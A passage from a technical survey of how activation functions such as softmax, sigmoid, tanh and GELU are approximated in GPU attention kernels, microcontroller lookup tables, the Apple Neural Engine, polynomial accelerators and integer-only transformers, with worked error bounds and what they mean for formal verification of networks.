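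Softmax is harder to isolate than tanh because fast GPU code spreads it over a larger computation. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use softmax mainly in attention. For each token of text, an attention layer computes a score for every token it may use, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of vectors called values. A text of 8,192 tokens has up to 67 million scores in each attention head, and writing them all to memory would be slow. FlashAttention, a widely used family of GPU kernels, therefore fuses the steps, processing the scores in blocks and never storing the full set.

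The stable softmax formula subtracts the largest score, but the kernel doesn't know the largest score until it has seen every block. It therefore keeps three running quantities for each row of scores: the maximum m so far, the sum ℓ of the exponentials and the unnormalized output O. The kernel works in base 2. Attention already scales its scores by a constant, and multiplying that constant by log₂ e makes the change of base free. For a new block with scaled scores x_j and values v_j, the updates are

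m′ = max(m, max_j x_j),
ℓ′ = 2^(m − m′)·ℓ + Σ_j 2^(x_j − m′),
O′ = 2^(m − m′)·O + Σ_j 2^(x_j − m′)·v_j.

After the last block, the kernel returns O/ℓ.

Suppose the first block has scores 1 and 3 with values 10 and 20, and the second has scores 4 and 2 with values 30 and 40. After the first block, m = 3, ℓ = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and O = 2.5 + 20 = 22.5. The second block raises the maximum to 4, so the kernel halves ℓ and O before adding the new terms. This gives ℓ = 0.625 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.875 and O = 11.25 + 30 + 10 = 51.25, and the output is 51.25/1.875 = 27.33. Applying softmax to all four scores at once gives the same answer.

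Because the fused kernel divides last, it never computes the normalized softmax weights. Many verifiers treat softmax as a separate operation with its own inputs and outputs, but the kernel has no values that correspond to those outputs. Any δ for this code therefore has to come from comparing whole attention layers.

*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) saves time by skipping most of the rescaling. Its kernel, written for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, updates m only if the new maximum exceeds the old one by more than a threshold, typically 8. In the example, the maximum rises by only 1, so m stays at 3. The exponentials in the second block are then 2 and 0.5, which gives ℓ = 3.75, O = 102.5 and the same output, 27.33.

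The threshold makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but on the chip, rescaling changes the rounding. Each GPU thread handles one row, threads run in groups of 32, and the kernel rescales all 32 rows in a group if any one of them requires it. The last bits of one row's output can therefore depend on the scores in other rows.

The threshold also has to suit the number format. With a threshold of 8, an exponential can reach 2⁸ = 256. The largest number in E4M3, a common 8-bit floating-point format, is 448, so weights stored in this format have little room above 256. Some kernels also multiply the weights by 2ᶜ to keep small ones from rounding to zero. *FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026), a family of low-precision attention kernels, therefore requires c plus the threshold to stay below log₂ 448, or about 8.8. If the sum exceeds this limit, weights can saturate at 448 and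 corrupt the output without producing a NaN or an error message.

### Exponentials in software on Blackwell

On a B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip, each multiprocessor performs 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle in 16-bit arithmetic but only 16 exponentials. With vectors of length d = 128, each attention score takes 4d = 512 matrix operations and one exponential. For a block of 128 × 128 scores, Zadouri and colleagues calculate 1,024 cycles for the matrix operations and 1,024 for the exponentials. The previous generation, Hopper, had the same exponential rate but half the matrix rate, so the matrix operations took twice as long as the exponentials, which could run at the same time without adding to the total.

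FlashAttention-4 therefore computes some of its exponentials on the general-purpose FMA units, at the same time as the special function unit computes the rest. The method is range reduction followed by a polynomial, as on a CPU:

1. Replace x by −127 if it is smaller.
2. Find n, the largest whole number not above x, by adding and subtracting 2²³ + 2²² with rounding set to round down.
3. Compute the fraction f = x − n, which lies between 0 and 1.
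4. Approximate 2^f by a polynomial of degree 3.
5. Add n to the exponent bits of the result.

The team's blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, gives the polynomial as approximately 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³. For x = −1.3, n is −2 and f is 0.7. The polynomial gives 1.62454, and multiplying by 2⁻² gives 0.406135. The true value of 2ˣ is 0.406126.

Without the clamp in the first step, x = −130 would make the exponent field negative in the last step, and the subtraction would borrow from the sign bit. The result would be −2¹²⁶, about −8.5 × 10³⁷, when the true value is practically zero. Velikonivtsev and colleagues removed the clamp from their own polynomial and ran the kernel on data from a trained model. The cosine similarity between the kernel's output and the correct output, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, fell to −0.012.

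Zadouri and colleagues measured the accuracy of 2ˣ on four million random inputs between 0 and 1. They also measured it after rounding to BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant bits, because the kernel rounds its weights to BF16 before multiplying them by the values. The largest relative errors were:

| Method | Before rounding | After rounding to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware instruction | 0.00000014 | 0.00389 |
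| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.0000877 | 0.00390 |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.0000031 | 0.00389 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 0.00000014 | 0.00389 |

The degree-3 polynomial is about 600 times less accurate than the hardware, but rounding to BF16 hides nearly all of the difference. Zadouri and colleagues report that the two methods agree to within one BF16 ulp on 99% of inputs. They probably agree exactly on about 99% and differ by one ulp on the rest, because the polynomial's average error is about 1% of the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers, so the two results round differently only about 1% of the time.

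The polynomial method is less accurate than the hardware instruction but easier to handle in a proof about e. It uses a few additions and FMAs, whose results IEEE 754 specifies exactly, and a polynomial with known coefficients, so anyone can derive a rigorous error bound for it. An error bound for the hardware instruction has to rely on either test results or a model of the circuit.

However, the kernel uses both methods in the same row. The polynomial needs more registers and takes longer per result, so developers use it for only 10–25% of the entries in a row and tune the share by experiment. Two tokens with equal scores can therefore receive slightly different weights depending on their positions in the block. Exact softmax always gives equal scores equal weights. A verifier might reasonably assume this symmetry, which holds for s but fails for e.

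### Different exponentials on different chips

Faster hardware removes the reason for using the polynomial. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes 32 exponentials per cycle per multiprocessor, twice as many as the B200. Velikonivtsev and colleagues choose the share of polynomial exponentials separately for each GPU and number format. On the B300, the polynomial slowed down the configuration that uses E4M3 throughout, so they switched it off there and gained 17–33% in speed. The same library running the same network thus computes exponentials differently on a B300 than on a B200. A verification claim must either name the chip or use an error bound that allows for the less accurate method.

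Software updates can have a similar effect. According to the *FlashAttention-4* blog post, newer versions of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network kernels, include many of the new kernel's optimizations. Updating cuDNN may therefore change the arithmetic used to run a network, even if the network itself stays the same.

The exponential can also change between training and deployment. FLAMIA offers two cruder versions for inference only, based on the approximation 2ˣ ≈ 2ⁿ(1 + f), where n is the integer part of x and f is the fractional part. This approximation draws a straight line between neighbouring powers of two. The line is up to 6.1% too high, so both versions shift it to balance the errors. If the kernel stores weights in a 4-bit format whose neighbouring values are at least 33% apart, the approximate weight almost always rounds to the same value as the exact one. In the 8-bit E4M3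 format, neighbouring values are only 7–12.5% apart, so the error would change the rounded value more often. The kernel therefore uses the approximation for five of every eight pairs of exponentials and the hardware for the rest.

Velikonivtsev and colleagues do not use these versions in training, so a model can compute exponentials one way during training and another way once deployed. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, has to reproduce the exponentials of the forward pass. They found that a mismatch can destabilize training even if the results of a single step look accurate. Using these versions in both passes would avoid the mismatch, but it lost more time than it saved.

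### Coarse softmax in pretrained language models

Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, asked how accurate softmax needs to be in language models. In ten models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, they replaced only the step that converts attention scores to attention weights, usually in every layer, and left the parameters unchanged. They measured the effect on perplexity (the exponential of the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better) over about 199,000 predictions on Wikipedia text.

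Keeping only the largest half of the weights in each row raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's perplexity by 0.131%. Keeping the largest quarter raised it by 0.828%, and keeping the largest 1% raised it by 90%. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues divided each row's range of scores into 32 intervals, narrower near the maximum, and rounded every score to the nearest boundary. This raised perplexity by less than 1% in all ten models.

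The relative sizes of the weights did matter. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept only the tokens scoring above the row's average and gave them either their softmax weights or equal weights, changing one layer at a time. Equal weights were worse in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Zhu and colleagues then built a coarse exponential, Rowmax-H15, into FlashAttention-4. It rounds x to the nearest half and returns either a power of two or 1.5 times a power of two. For x = −1.3, it rounds to −1.5 and returns 1.5 × 2⁻² = 0.375. The following table compares the approximations at this input and over all inputs, with errors relative to the true value:

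| Approximation of 2ˣ | Result at x = −1.3 | Error there | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-3 polynomial | 0.406135 | 0.002% | 0.009% |
| Straight line, unshifted | 0.425 | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Rowmax-H15 | 0.375 | 7.7% | 26% |

The largest error of Rowmax-H15 is about 3,000 times that of the polynomial, and rounding to BF16 no longer hides it. Yet perplexity rose by only 0.091% in Mistral-7B and 0.492% in Llama-3.1-70B, with three other models in between. With 8-bit inputs and texts of 8,192 tokens, the attention kernel ran 12.4% faster on a B200 when each token could attend only to earlier ones, and 25.8% faster without that restriction. Zhu and colleagues measured perplexity under different conditions, with BF16 inputs and blocks of 2,048 tokens. At that length, their kernel was slower than the original in timed calls. For 8-bit inputs, they only simulated the effect on accuracy,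 in one model.

A transfer argument could make little use of this tolerance. In the worst case, Rowmax-H15 makes one token's exponential 26% too large and the sum of exponentials 16% too small, so the token's weight is 50% too large. A proof that allowed for such errors in every attention layer would need a very large margin, although the average effect on the model is slight.

The size of the error also predicts the damage poorly. With 21 intervals in Qwen2.5-1.5B, making the intervals narrower near the maximum and wider elsewhere increased the typical error in the logarithms of the weights by 27.9%, but reduced the added loss by 71.7%. Zhu and colleagues also tested making the weights more equal against making them more concentrated, with both changes set to move the weights equally far from softmax on average. Making them more equal did more damage in seven models and less in two, with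 no clear difference in the tenth.

Perplexity is an average, so it can stay nearly the same even when individual predictions change. An even coarser version, Rowmax-PoT, rounds every weight to a power of two relative to the largest in its row. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised perplexity by only 0.310%, but the model's most likely next token changed in 3.8% of cases. A robustness proof is typically about the model's top choice on particular inputs, so a small rise in perplexity does not show that the proof still holds after the rounding.

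## Lookup tables in microcontrollers and neural accelerators

Microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors and household appliances, often lack floating-point hardware, so they run quantized networks in integer arithmetic. They can avoid most of the arithmetic for activations by using a lookup table. An 8-bit input has only 256 possible values, so a table of 256 one-byte outputs defines the whole function, and the processor evaluates the activation by reading one byte from memory.

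### Direct tables

As in the opening example, the output of the 8-bit sigmoid has scale 1/256 and zero point −128, but the LiteRT specification from Google leaves the input scale to the network. With an input scale of 1/16 and a zero point of 0, for example, the codes from −128 to 127 stand for values from −8 to 7.9375. To fill the table, a program computes the sigmoid of each value, multiplies it by 256, rounds to the nearest whole number, replaces 256 with 255 and subtracts 128. Six of the entries are:

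| Input code | z | 256 · s(z) | Stored code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | −8 | 0.09 | −128 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 128.00 | 0 | 0.50000 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 132.00 | 4 | 0.51563 |
| 16 | 1 | 187.15 | 59 | 0.73047 |
| 48 | 3 | 243.86 | 116 | 0.95313 |
| 127 | 7.9375 | 255.91 | 127 | 0.99609 |

The outputs at 1 and 3 are the chip's outputs in that example. Near zero, the sigmoid rises by about 4/256 from one input code to the next, so the table skips three of every four output codes there. Only 118 of the 256 possible outputs occur.

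Two of the table's three sources of error are rounding and saturation. Rounding the output to a multiple of 1/256 changes it by at most half a step, which is 1/512 or about 0.00195. From z = 6.25 upward, the output saturates at the table's largest value, 255/256, and the error approaches 1/256, or about 0.0039, as z increases.

The third source of error is input rounding. The layer's weighted sum, z, has more than 8 bits of precision, so the processor has to round it to a multiple of 1/16 before the lookup. This moves z by up to 1/32. Because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, the output moves by up to 1/128, or about 0.0078. For example, z = 1.03 rounds to 1, and the table returns 0.73047. The true value is 0.73692, so the error is 0.00645. Input rounding causes 0.00586 of this, and output rounding causes the other 0.00059.

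With all errors combined, the table's output is within 0.0098 of the ideal sigmoid. A proof should count the input rounding exactly once, so if the verifier already models the preceding layer as producing 8-bit codes, the activation adds an error of less than 0.0039.

A finer input scale is better only if the weighted sums stay within the smaller range it covers. At a scale of 1/32, the error from input rounding falls to 0.0039, but the codes cover only values from −4 to 3.97. The processor replaces larger values with 3.97, for which the table returns 251/256, so the error for large z rises to almost 0.02.

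A direct table is a step function of the unrounded z, flat between rounding boundaries with a jump at each one. In the example table, z = 0.0312 gives 0.5 and z = 0.0313 gives 0.5156, while the ideal sigmoid changes by only 0.000025 between these inputs. A proof that relies on the sigmoid's slope never exceeding 1/4 is therefore valid for s but not for e.

Saturation also breaks the symmetry s(−z) = 1 − s(z). The table returns 255/256 at z = 7 and 0 at z = −7, which don't add up to 1. LiteRT prescribes scale 1/128 and zero point 0 for tanh, so 8-bit tanh outputs run from −1 to 127/128 and lose their symmetry in the same way. A verifier that analyzed only positive inputs and inferred the rest by symmetry would get some values wrong.

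Softmax has the same output format as the sigmoid, but no 256-entry table can hold it because each output depends on every input. A table can still supply the exponentials. With this output format, if 1,000 classes have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.001, which is less than half an output step. All the outputs then round to 0, so they add up to 0 instead of 1. A property stating that some class always receives a positive probability would hold for exact softmax but fail for the quantized version.

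Since LiteRT does not require bit-exact results, Google offers tests with tolerances for each operation, gathered from several models. A chip can pass these tests with a slightly different table, so a verifier needs the table as well as the output format to prove a claim about e.

### Interpolated tables

Direct tables become impractical for 16-bit inputs because they need 65,536 entries. At two bytes per entry, the table would take up 128 KiB, more than many microcontrollers have available. The usual alternative is to store the function's values at evenly spaced points and interpolate linearly between them.

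The error of these lines has a simple bound. Let a and b = a + h be neighbouring knots, let L be the line through s(a) and s(b), and let x lie between a and b. Choose the number K so that

g(t) = s(t) − L(t) − K(t − a)(t − b)

is zero at t = x. It is also zero at a and b. Between two zeros of a smooth function, its derivative must be zero somewhere (Rolle's theorem). So g′ has at least two zeros and g″ has at least one, at some point ξ. L is straight and contributes nothing to g″, so s″(ξ) − 2K = 0, and therefore

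s(x) − L(x) = ½ · s″(ξ) · (x − a)(x − b).

The distance product (x − a)(b − x) is largest halfway between the knots, where it is h²/4. This gives

|s(x) − L(x)| ≤ h²/8 · max|s″|.

For the sigmoid, s″ = s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). Its largest absolute value is √3/18, or about 0.0962, at x ≈ ±1.32.

ML Platform's *TOSA 1.0.2 specification* contains a table of this kind. TOSA, the Tensor Operator Set Architecture, is a common set of operations into which compilers translate networks and which chip makers implement. Its example for a 16-bit sigmoid has 513 entries covering −16 to 16 in steps of 1/16. The bound is then 1/2048 · 0.0962, or about 0.000047. The direct table above has the same step, but its input rounding can cause an error of 0.0078, about 166 times as much. The specification gives similar tables for tanh and the error function, and the same formula bounds their errors:

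| Function | Range | Step h | max of \|s″\| | Interpolation error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | −16 to 16 | 1/16 | 0.0962 | 0.000047 |
| tanh | −8 to 8 | 1/32 | 0.7698 | 0.000094 |
| Error function | −4 to 4 | 1/64 | 0.9679 | 0.000030 |

The sign of the error before rounding is also known, so a verifier needs to allow for that error in only one direction at any given x. The lines lie on or below the sigmoid for positive x, where it curves downwards, and on or above it for negative x.

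In the TOSA lookup, the upper 9 bits of the 16-bit input select a knot, and the lower 7 bits give the position between that knot and the next. With an input scale of 1/2048, z = 1.03 becomes code 2,109, which lies 61/128 of the way from the knot at 1 to the knot at 1.0625. The stored values are 23,955 and 24,352, in units of 1/32,768. Interpolation gives

23,955 + 397 · 61/128 ≈ 24,144.2.

After rounding to 16 bits, the output is 24,144/32,768, or 0.73682. The true value is 0.73692, so the error is about 0.0001, compared with 0.00645 for the direct table.

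In the example, rounding the stored values and rounding the output can each add about 0.000015 to the interpolation error, and rounding the input to a multiple of 1/2048 can add 0.000061. The error bound for the complete 16-bit sigmoid is thus about 0.00014, and input rounding is again the largest part. The 16-bit table also saturates because its largest entry is 32,767/32,768, but the resulting error is only 0.00003.

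Before rounding, an interpolated table is a piecewise-linear function, like the surrogate p. Rounding turns it into a step function, with much smaller steps than those of the 8-bit table.

AMD's *Lookup Table Configuration* (2026), part of the documentation for a software library for AMD hardware, describes tables that store a slope and an offset for each segment instead of the values at the knots. The processor then doesn't have to compute the slope, but rounding may leave neighbouring segments slightly misaligned, so the approximation can jump slightly at a knot or even drop where the true function rises. In TOSA's lookup, neighbouring segments always meet because they use the same stored value at the knot. Its output never decreases if the stored values never decrease.

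### What TOSA makes exact

TOSA is stricter than LiteRT about integer operations. Its TABLE operation covers both kinds of lookup, with 256 entries for 8-bit inputs and 513 for 16-bit inputs, and every compliant implementation must return exactly the same results for the same table and input. However, the sigmoid table in the specification is only an example. Each implementation can use a table that suits the input's scale and zero point, so two compilers can build different tables from the same network.

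For instance, one compiler might compute each entry of an 8-bit table directly, while another derives the entries from the 513-entry table, as the specification suggests. The second method adds an error of at most 0.000062, or 0.016 of an 8-bit output step. This error changes an entry only if the exact value lies that close to the midpoint between two output codes, so at most a few of the 256 entries are likely to differ, each by one code. Once the compiler has put its table into the TOSA program, the activation is fixed, because the integer version of TOSA normally requires the table to be constant. A verifier that reads the compiled program instead of the original network therefore has e in full.

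Arm's compiler for its Ethos-U accelerators, which run networks on small devices, handles the 8-bit case with a lookup table. *TOSA*, a change to the compiler's source code by Gustavsson, mapped the TABLE operation to the hardware's lookup table, provided the table is constant. It also covered 8-bit sigmoid and tanh operations from TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT.

TOSA allows an implementation of floating-point sigmoid to return any value within a tolerance that grows with |x|, and the tolerances can change between versions. According to the release notes on Arm's site, version 1.0.0 increased the allowable error for tanh and the exponential, among other functions. A proof that takes its δ from the specification should therefore name the version. ML Platform's *TOSA Roadmap* scheduled version 1.1 for May 2026 and promised backward compatibility with 1.0, so existing tables should keep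 working.

### Tables in the Apple Neural Engine

A verifier can read TOSA's rules, but Apple has published almost nothing at this level of detail about the Apple Neural Engine, a matrix accelerator in every iPhone chip since 2017 and every Mac chip since the M1. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, reconstructed the design by measuring M1 and M5 chips and decompiling Apple's compiler, driver and firmware.

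The engine multiplies in the 16-bit floating-point format (fp16), which has 11 significant bits, and accumulates sums in a wider format. ReLU needs no table because it is a maximum. For sigmoid, tanh, GELU, the exponential and most other activations, the engine uses a piecewise-linear table with 33 knots. It maps the input to one of the 32 segments, multiplies the input by that segment's slope and adds an intercept, all in fp16. Outside the table's range, it returns a constant limit for the function.

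When a network contains a sigmoid, the compiler also replaces the engine's plain sigmoid table with a high-precision one, and the network's author doesn't see the change. The high-precision table covers a wider range and has finer segments near the middle, where the sigmoid is almost straight. Because the chip has two tables for the same function, a verifier has to know which one the compiler chose.

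The largest absolute errors Bryngelson measured were 0.0034 for sigmoid, 0.0017 for tanh and 0.0059 for GELU. Bryngelson attributes them to fp16 storage and adds that the outputs match the exact function, rounded to fp16, to about half a unit in the last place. The largest sigmoid and tanh errors can't be that small. Between 0.5 and 1, fp16 numbers are about 0.00049 apart, so half a unit is about 0.00024, and it is smaller for outputs below 0.5. The sigmoid error is at least 14 times half a unit, and the tanh error at least 7 times. The GELU error would fit within half a unit only at an output of 16 or more, where fp16 numbers are far enough apart.

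The interpolation bound better explains the sigmoid error. With 32 equal segments from −8 to 8, for example, h would be 1/2 and the error could reach 0.0030, so the measured 0.0034 is about what one would expect from a table of this size. The half-unit figure may well describe typical inputs, but a proof should use the larger errors, and even these are measurements rather than proved bounds. Since fp16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, testing every input would establish the maximum error for a given chip.

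The tables also have a small bias at zero. The GELU table that Bryngelson decoded returns −0.000543 at x = 0, where the exact value is 0, and the table for Swish, x·s(x), returns −0.001259. The bias comes from the table rather than from fp16 storage, because fp16 represents 0 exactly and its numbers near −0.0005 are only about 0.0000005 apart. Bryngelson describes the bias as below the precision of fp16 storage, which is roughly right only for outputs close to 1. The bias has the same sign for every neuron whose input is zero, so it can add up in the next layer, whereas random rounding errors would partly cancel.

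### Infinity and NaN on the Neural Engine

Some of the table's errors at extreme inputs are unbounded. Softplus, ln(1 + exp(x)), is a smooth approximation of ReLU that approaches x for large x, but the engine returns 0 for an input of infinity. It also returns 0 for SoftSign at infinity, where the limit is 1.

On the M1, the output of a matrix multiplication becomes infinite at 32,768, about half the largest fp16 number. If a layer's weighted sum is 40,000, a softplus after it could therefore return 0 instead of 40,000. Normal inputs should rarely produce such large sums, but a proof covers every input in its region, so it has to rule them out.

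The engine also treats NaN unusually, converting any NaN in its input to positive infinity and never producing a NaN itself. Sigmoid and tanh of NaN are therefore 1, and softmax assigns a probability of 1 to a NaN score. Operations that should result in NaN, such as infinity minus infinity or zero times infinity, return 0.

In ordinary floating-point software, a NaN spreads to the output, where a simple check can detect it. On the Neural Engine, the same fault produces a normal-looking answer, possibly a very confident one. An output without NaNs therefore does not show that the computation stayed within the range a proof assumed, so the proof has to bound the intermediate values.

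The engine's softmax subtracts the maximum score before taking exponentials, so it does not overflow. For scores of 1000, 1, 2 and 3, it returns 1, 0, 0 and 0. A programmer who builds softmax from separate exponentials loses this protection.

Bryngelson ran the same compiled program on the same input up to 200 times on an M1's engine and got identical bits every time. Recompiling the program, restarting the process and changing the batch size didn't change the output either. For a fixed program on an M1, e therefore appears to be a single function instead of a set of possible outputs, and in this respect the engine is easier to verify than most parallel hardware. Other chips may give different results. In one test the exact sum was 2,049, which fp16 can't represent because it has only even numbers in that range. The M1 returned 2,048 and the M5 returned 2,050. An app also can't normally be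 sure that the engine ran, because Apple's Core ML framework decides which processor runs each part of a network.

### Polynomials in place of tables

Each activation function needs its own table, so some recent accelerator designs use polynomials instead. The hardware then consists of multipliers and adders, and only the coefficients change between functions. The polynomials are similar to those in a C library, but the arithmetic is much less precise.

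Schaible, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Systolic Array Architecture for Nonlinear Activation Functions and Softmax Computation*, describe a grid of small processing elements. Each element multiplies the result from the one above by the input x, adds the next coefficient and passes the new result down, so a column of ten can evaluate a polynomial of degree 9. They obtain the coefficients by interpolating the function at Chebyshev nodes, which are denser towards the ends of the interval and keep the largest error low. Outside a limited interval, the unit returns the function's limit, which is 0 or 1 for the sigmoid and −1 or 1 for tanh.

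Raising the polynomial's degree does not always improve accuracy in this design, because the design stores numbers as multiples of 1/4096. Rounding a coefficient moves it by up to 1/8192. For the coefficient of x⁹, this changes the polynomial by up to 0.06 at x = 2 and up to 2.4 at x = 3. Schaible and colleagues tried many combinations of degree and interval, and chose degree 9 on the interval from −2 to 2 for tanh and degree 5 on the interval from −3 to 3 for the sigmoid.

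*CAMTA* (Soto-Porras, Fonseca-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) uses lower-degree polynomials and more regions. Two adjustable thresholds divide the inputs into three regions. In each region, the unit evaluates a polynomial of degree 3 or less, or returns zero, another constant or the input itself. The configurations also use symmetry. For GELU, the unit applies one cubic from 0 to 1.5, another from 1.5 to 3 and the identity above 3, and it computes the outputs for negative inputs from the relation GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x.

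The following table lists the largest absolute errors of both designs and of two alternatives that Schaible and colleagues tested. One joins line segments of width 0.25, and the other is CORDIC, an iterative method based on shifts and additions. The test range was −4 to 4 for some and −8 to 8 for others.

| Method | Sigmoid | tanh | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Neural Engine, 33-knot tables | 0.0034 | 0.0017 | 0.0059 |
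| CAMTA, up to three regions | 0.0080 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Chebyshev polynomial, clipped | 0.0474 | 0.0360 | – |
| Line segments, clipped | 0.0471 | 0.0354 | – |
| CORDIC | 0.0540 | 0.1079 | – |

The two errors in the table for the Chebyshev unit come from clipping. The true sigmoid is 0.9526 at x = 3, but the unit returns 1 just above that point, so the error is 0.0474. The same happens with tanh at x = 2, where the true value is 0.9640 and the error is 0.0360. The line segments have almost the same largest errors because Schaible and colleagues clipped them at the same points. Without clipping, the sigmoid's error bound for segments of width 0.25 would be 0.00075.

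These jumps can invalidate a bound proved for the ideal sigmoid. The ideal function stays below 0.96 for every input up to 3.1, but this unit returns 1 for inputs between 3 and 3.1. A verifier cannot infer this from the sigmoid's mean error of 0.009. It could allow for an error of 0.0474 at every input, but errors that large occur only just outside the clipping points, so a bound that varies with the input would preserve much more of the margin.

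CAMTA's sigmoid returns a constant for inputs above 4.5. That constant can't be 1, because the true sigmoid is 0.9890 at 4.5 and the error there would be 0.0110, which exceeds the reported maximum of 0.0080. To stay within that maximum up to 8, the end of the tested range, the constant must lie between about 0.992 and 0.997. The output therefore never gets as close to 1 as the exact function does, so a property that requires an output of, for example, 0.999 for large inputs would fail.

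Softmax is harder to judge from a single error figure. Soto-Porras and colleagues use CAMTA only for the exponentials and do the sum and division on another processor. They report a largest error of 0.0000108 with 10,000 samples, but softmax over thousands of inputs produces very small outputs. If the samples form one vector spread evenly from −8 to 0, the largest output is about 0.0008, and the error is more than 1% of that.

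Schaible and colleagues approximate the exponential with a cubic between −5 and 0 and with zero below −5. The cubic that interpolates the exponential at the four Chebyshev nodes is 0.964 at x = 0, where it should be 1, and about −0.007 at x = −5. Rounding the coefficients will change these values slightly in the hardware, but a score almost 5 below the maximum could still receive a negative weight. An exact softmax output is always positive, and verifiers commonly rely on this.

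The outputs may also fail to add up to 1. With 256 inputs, the largest deviation was 0.021 for the Chebyshev unit, which has a hardware divider, and 1.021 for the line-segment design. Schaible and colleagues assumed that the line-segment design also approximates the division with line segments.

Soto-Porras and colleagues measured the other activations in the table at 10,000 evenly spaced inputs. CAMTA's inputs are multiples of 1/1024, so there are only 16,385 from −8 to 8. Testing them all would have given an exact bound with little extra work. Software can change CAMTA's thresholds, coefficients and modes while the unit is running, so such a bound would apply only to the configuration tested.

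## Integer-only GELU and softmax in quantized transformers

A quantized network with ReLU activations can run in integer arithmetic without approximating its activations. If q is an integer code and S a positive scale, then ReLU(Sq) = S·ReLU(q), so the processor can apply ReLU to the code and keep the scale. The scale also factors out of matrix multiplication. Between layers, the processor converts from one scale to another by multiplying by an integer and shifting the result right. For example, to multiply by 0.0123, it multiplies by 806 and shifts by 16 bits, because 806/2¹⁶ is about 0.0123.

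GELU and softmax can't be computed by applying them to the integer codes and multiplying the result by the scale. At a scale of 0.05, code 20 represents 1, and GELU(1) is 0.841. Applying GELU to the code gives 20, which still represents 1. Transformers also use layer normalization, which requires a square root to compute the standard deviation it divides by. Early quantized transformers converted their values back to floating point for these steps, which is impossible on a chip without floating-point hardware.

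*I-BERT* (Kim, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) runs RoBERTa, a language model of the BERT family, entirely in integers. It multiplies 8-bit codes, adds the products in 32 bits, applies GELU or softmax to the 32-bit sum, and only then rounds to 8 bits. A 256-entry table like the ones LiteRT uses can't take a 32-bit input, so I-BERT uses polynomials of degree 2 instead.

### GELU from a quadratic

The only difficult part of GELU(x) = x·½(1 + erf(x/√2)) is the error function. Kim and colleagues replace erf(u) with

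L(u) = sgn(u)·[a(min(|u|, −b) + b)² + 1], with a = −0.2888 and b = −1.769,

and call the resulting activation i-GELU. The error function is odd, so a formula for positive u is enough, and the sign function supplies the other half. The quadratic peaks at exactly 1 when u = 1.769, and the minimum in the formula holds it there for larger u.

For x = 1, u is 0.7071 and u + b is −1.0619. The square is 1.1276, so L(u) = 1 − 0.2888 × 1.1276 = 0.6743. This gives ½(1 + 0.6743) = 0.8372, against a true value of 0.8413. More values, in exact arithmetic:

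| x | GELU | i-GELU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2622 | 0.2724 | +0.0103 |
| 1 | 0.8413 | 0.8372 | −0.0042 |
| 1.3 | 1.1742 | 1.1644 | −0.0097 |
| 2.35 | 2.3279 | 2.3461 | +0.0182 |
| 3 | 2.9960 | 3.0000 | +0.0040 |

The difference between i-GELU and GELU is the same at −x as at x, and it is largest near |x| = 2.35. Beyond |x| = 1.769·√2, or about 2.50, L is exactly 1 or −1, so i-GELU returns x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. GELU is negative for every negative input, so the property that the output is below zero whenever the input is below −3 holds for GELU but fails for i-GELU.

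At zero, the quadratic equals 0.096 while erf equals 0, so L jumps from −0.096 to 0.096. Multiplying by x removes the jump but leaves a kink, where the slope of i-GELU changes from 0.452 just left of zero to 0.548 just right of it. GELU's slope at zero is 0.5. A verifier that bounds errors through the second derivative, as in the interpolation bound for lookup tables, would have to treat positive and negative inputs separately. The maximum slope is 1.129 for GELU and 1.151 for i-GELU.

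### The same formula in integer codes

To evaluate the quadratic on a code q with scale S, Kim and colleagues rewrite it as

a(Sq + b)² + c = aS²·[(q + b/S)² + c/(aS²)].

The bracket needs only integer operations once b/S and c/(aS²) have been replaced by whole numbers, which can happen before the network runs.

Take x = 1 at scale 0.05 again, so q = 20. The division by √2 goes into the scale, which becomes 0.035355. Then b/S is −50.03 and 1/(aS²) is −2,770.08. With both constants rounded to the nearest whole number, the steps are:

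1. (20 − 50)² − 2,770 = −1,870, the code for the error function.
2. −1,870 − 2,770 = −4,640, the code for 1 + erf.
3. 20 × (−4,640) = −92,800, the code for GELU.

The output scale is −0.000009025, so the result is 0.8375. The published algorithm rounds the constants down to −51 and −2,771, which changes the integer output to −91,620 and the result to 0.8269. This increases the error from 0.004 to 0.014. At the finer scale of 0.005, rounding down has much less effect, and the result is 0.8365.

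The scale can't be arbitrarily fine either. At scale 0.001 and x = 4, the product in the last step is about 55 billion in absolute value, while a signed 32-bit integer can hold at most about 2.1 billion. An implementation must use wider integers there or discard some bits first. The published algorithm doesn't specify which, so the polynomial alone doesn't determine e. Once the constants, widths and shifts are known, a verifier could model the computation bit by bit, as in bit-vector verification.

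### An exponential from shifts and a quadratic

For softmax, Kim and colleagues first subtract the maximum score, so every exponential has an input x ≤ 0. They then apply range reduction, with a remainder that is never positive:

exp(x) = 2⁻ᶻ·exp(r), where z = ⌊−x/ln 2⌋ and r = x + z·ln 2.

Dividing by 2ᶻ is a right shift by z bits. The remainder r lies between −ln 2 and 0, where a quadratic is accurate enough:

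exp(r) ≈ 0.3585(r + 1.353)² + 0.344.

For x = −2, z is 2 and r is −0.6137. The quadratic gives 0.53994, and shifting that right by two bits gives 0.13498. The true value of exp(−2) is 0.13534.

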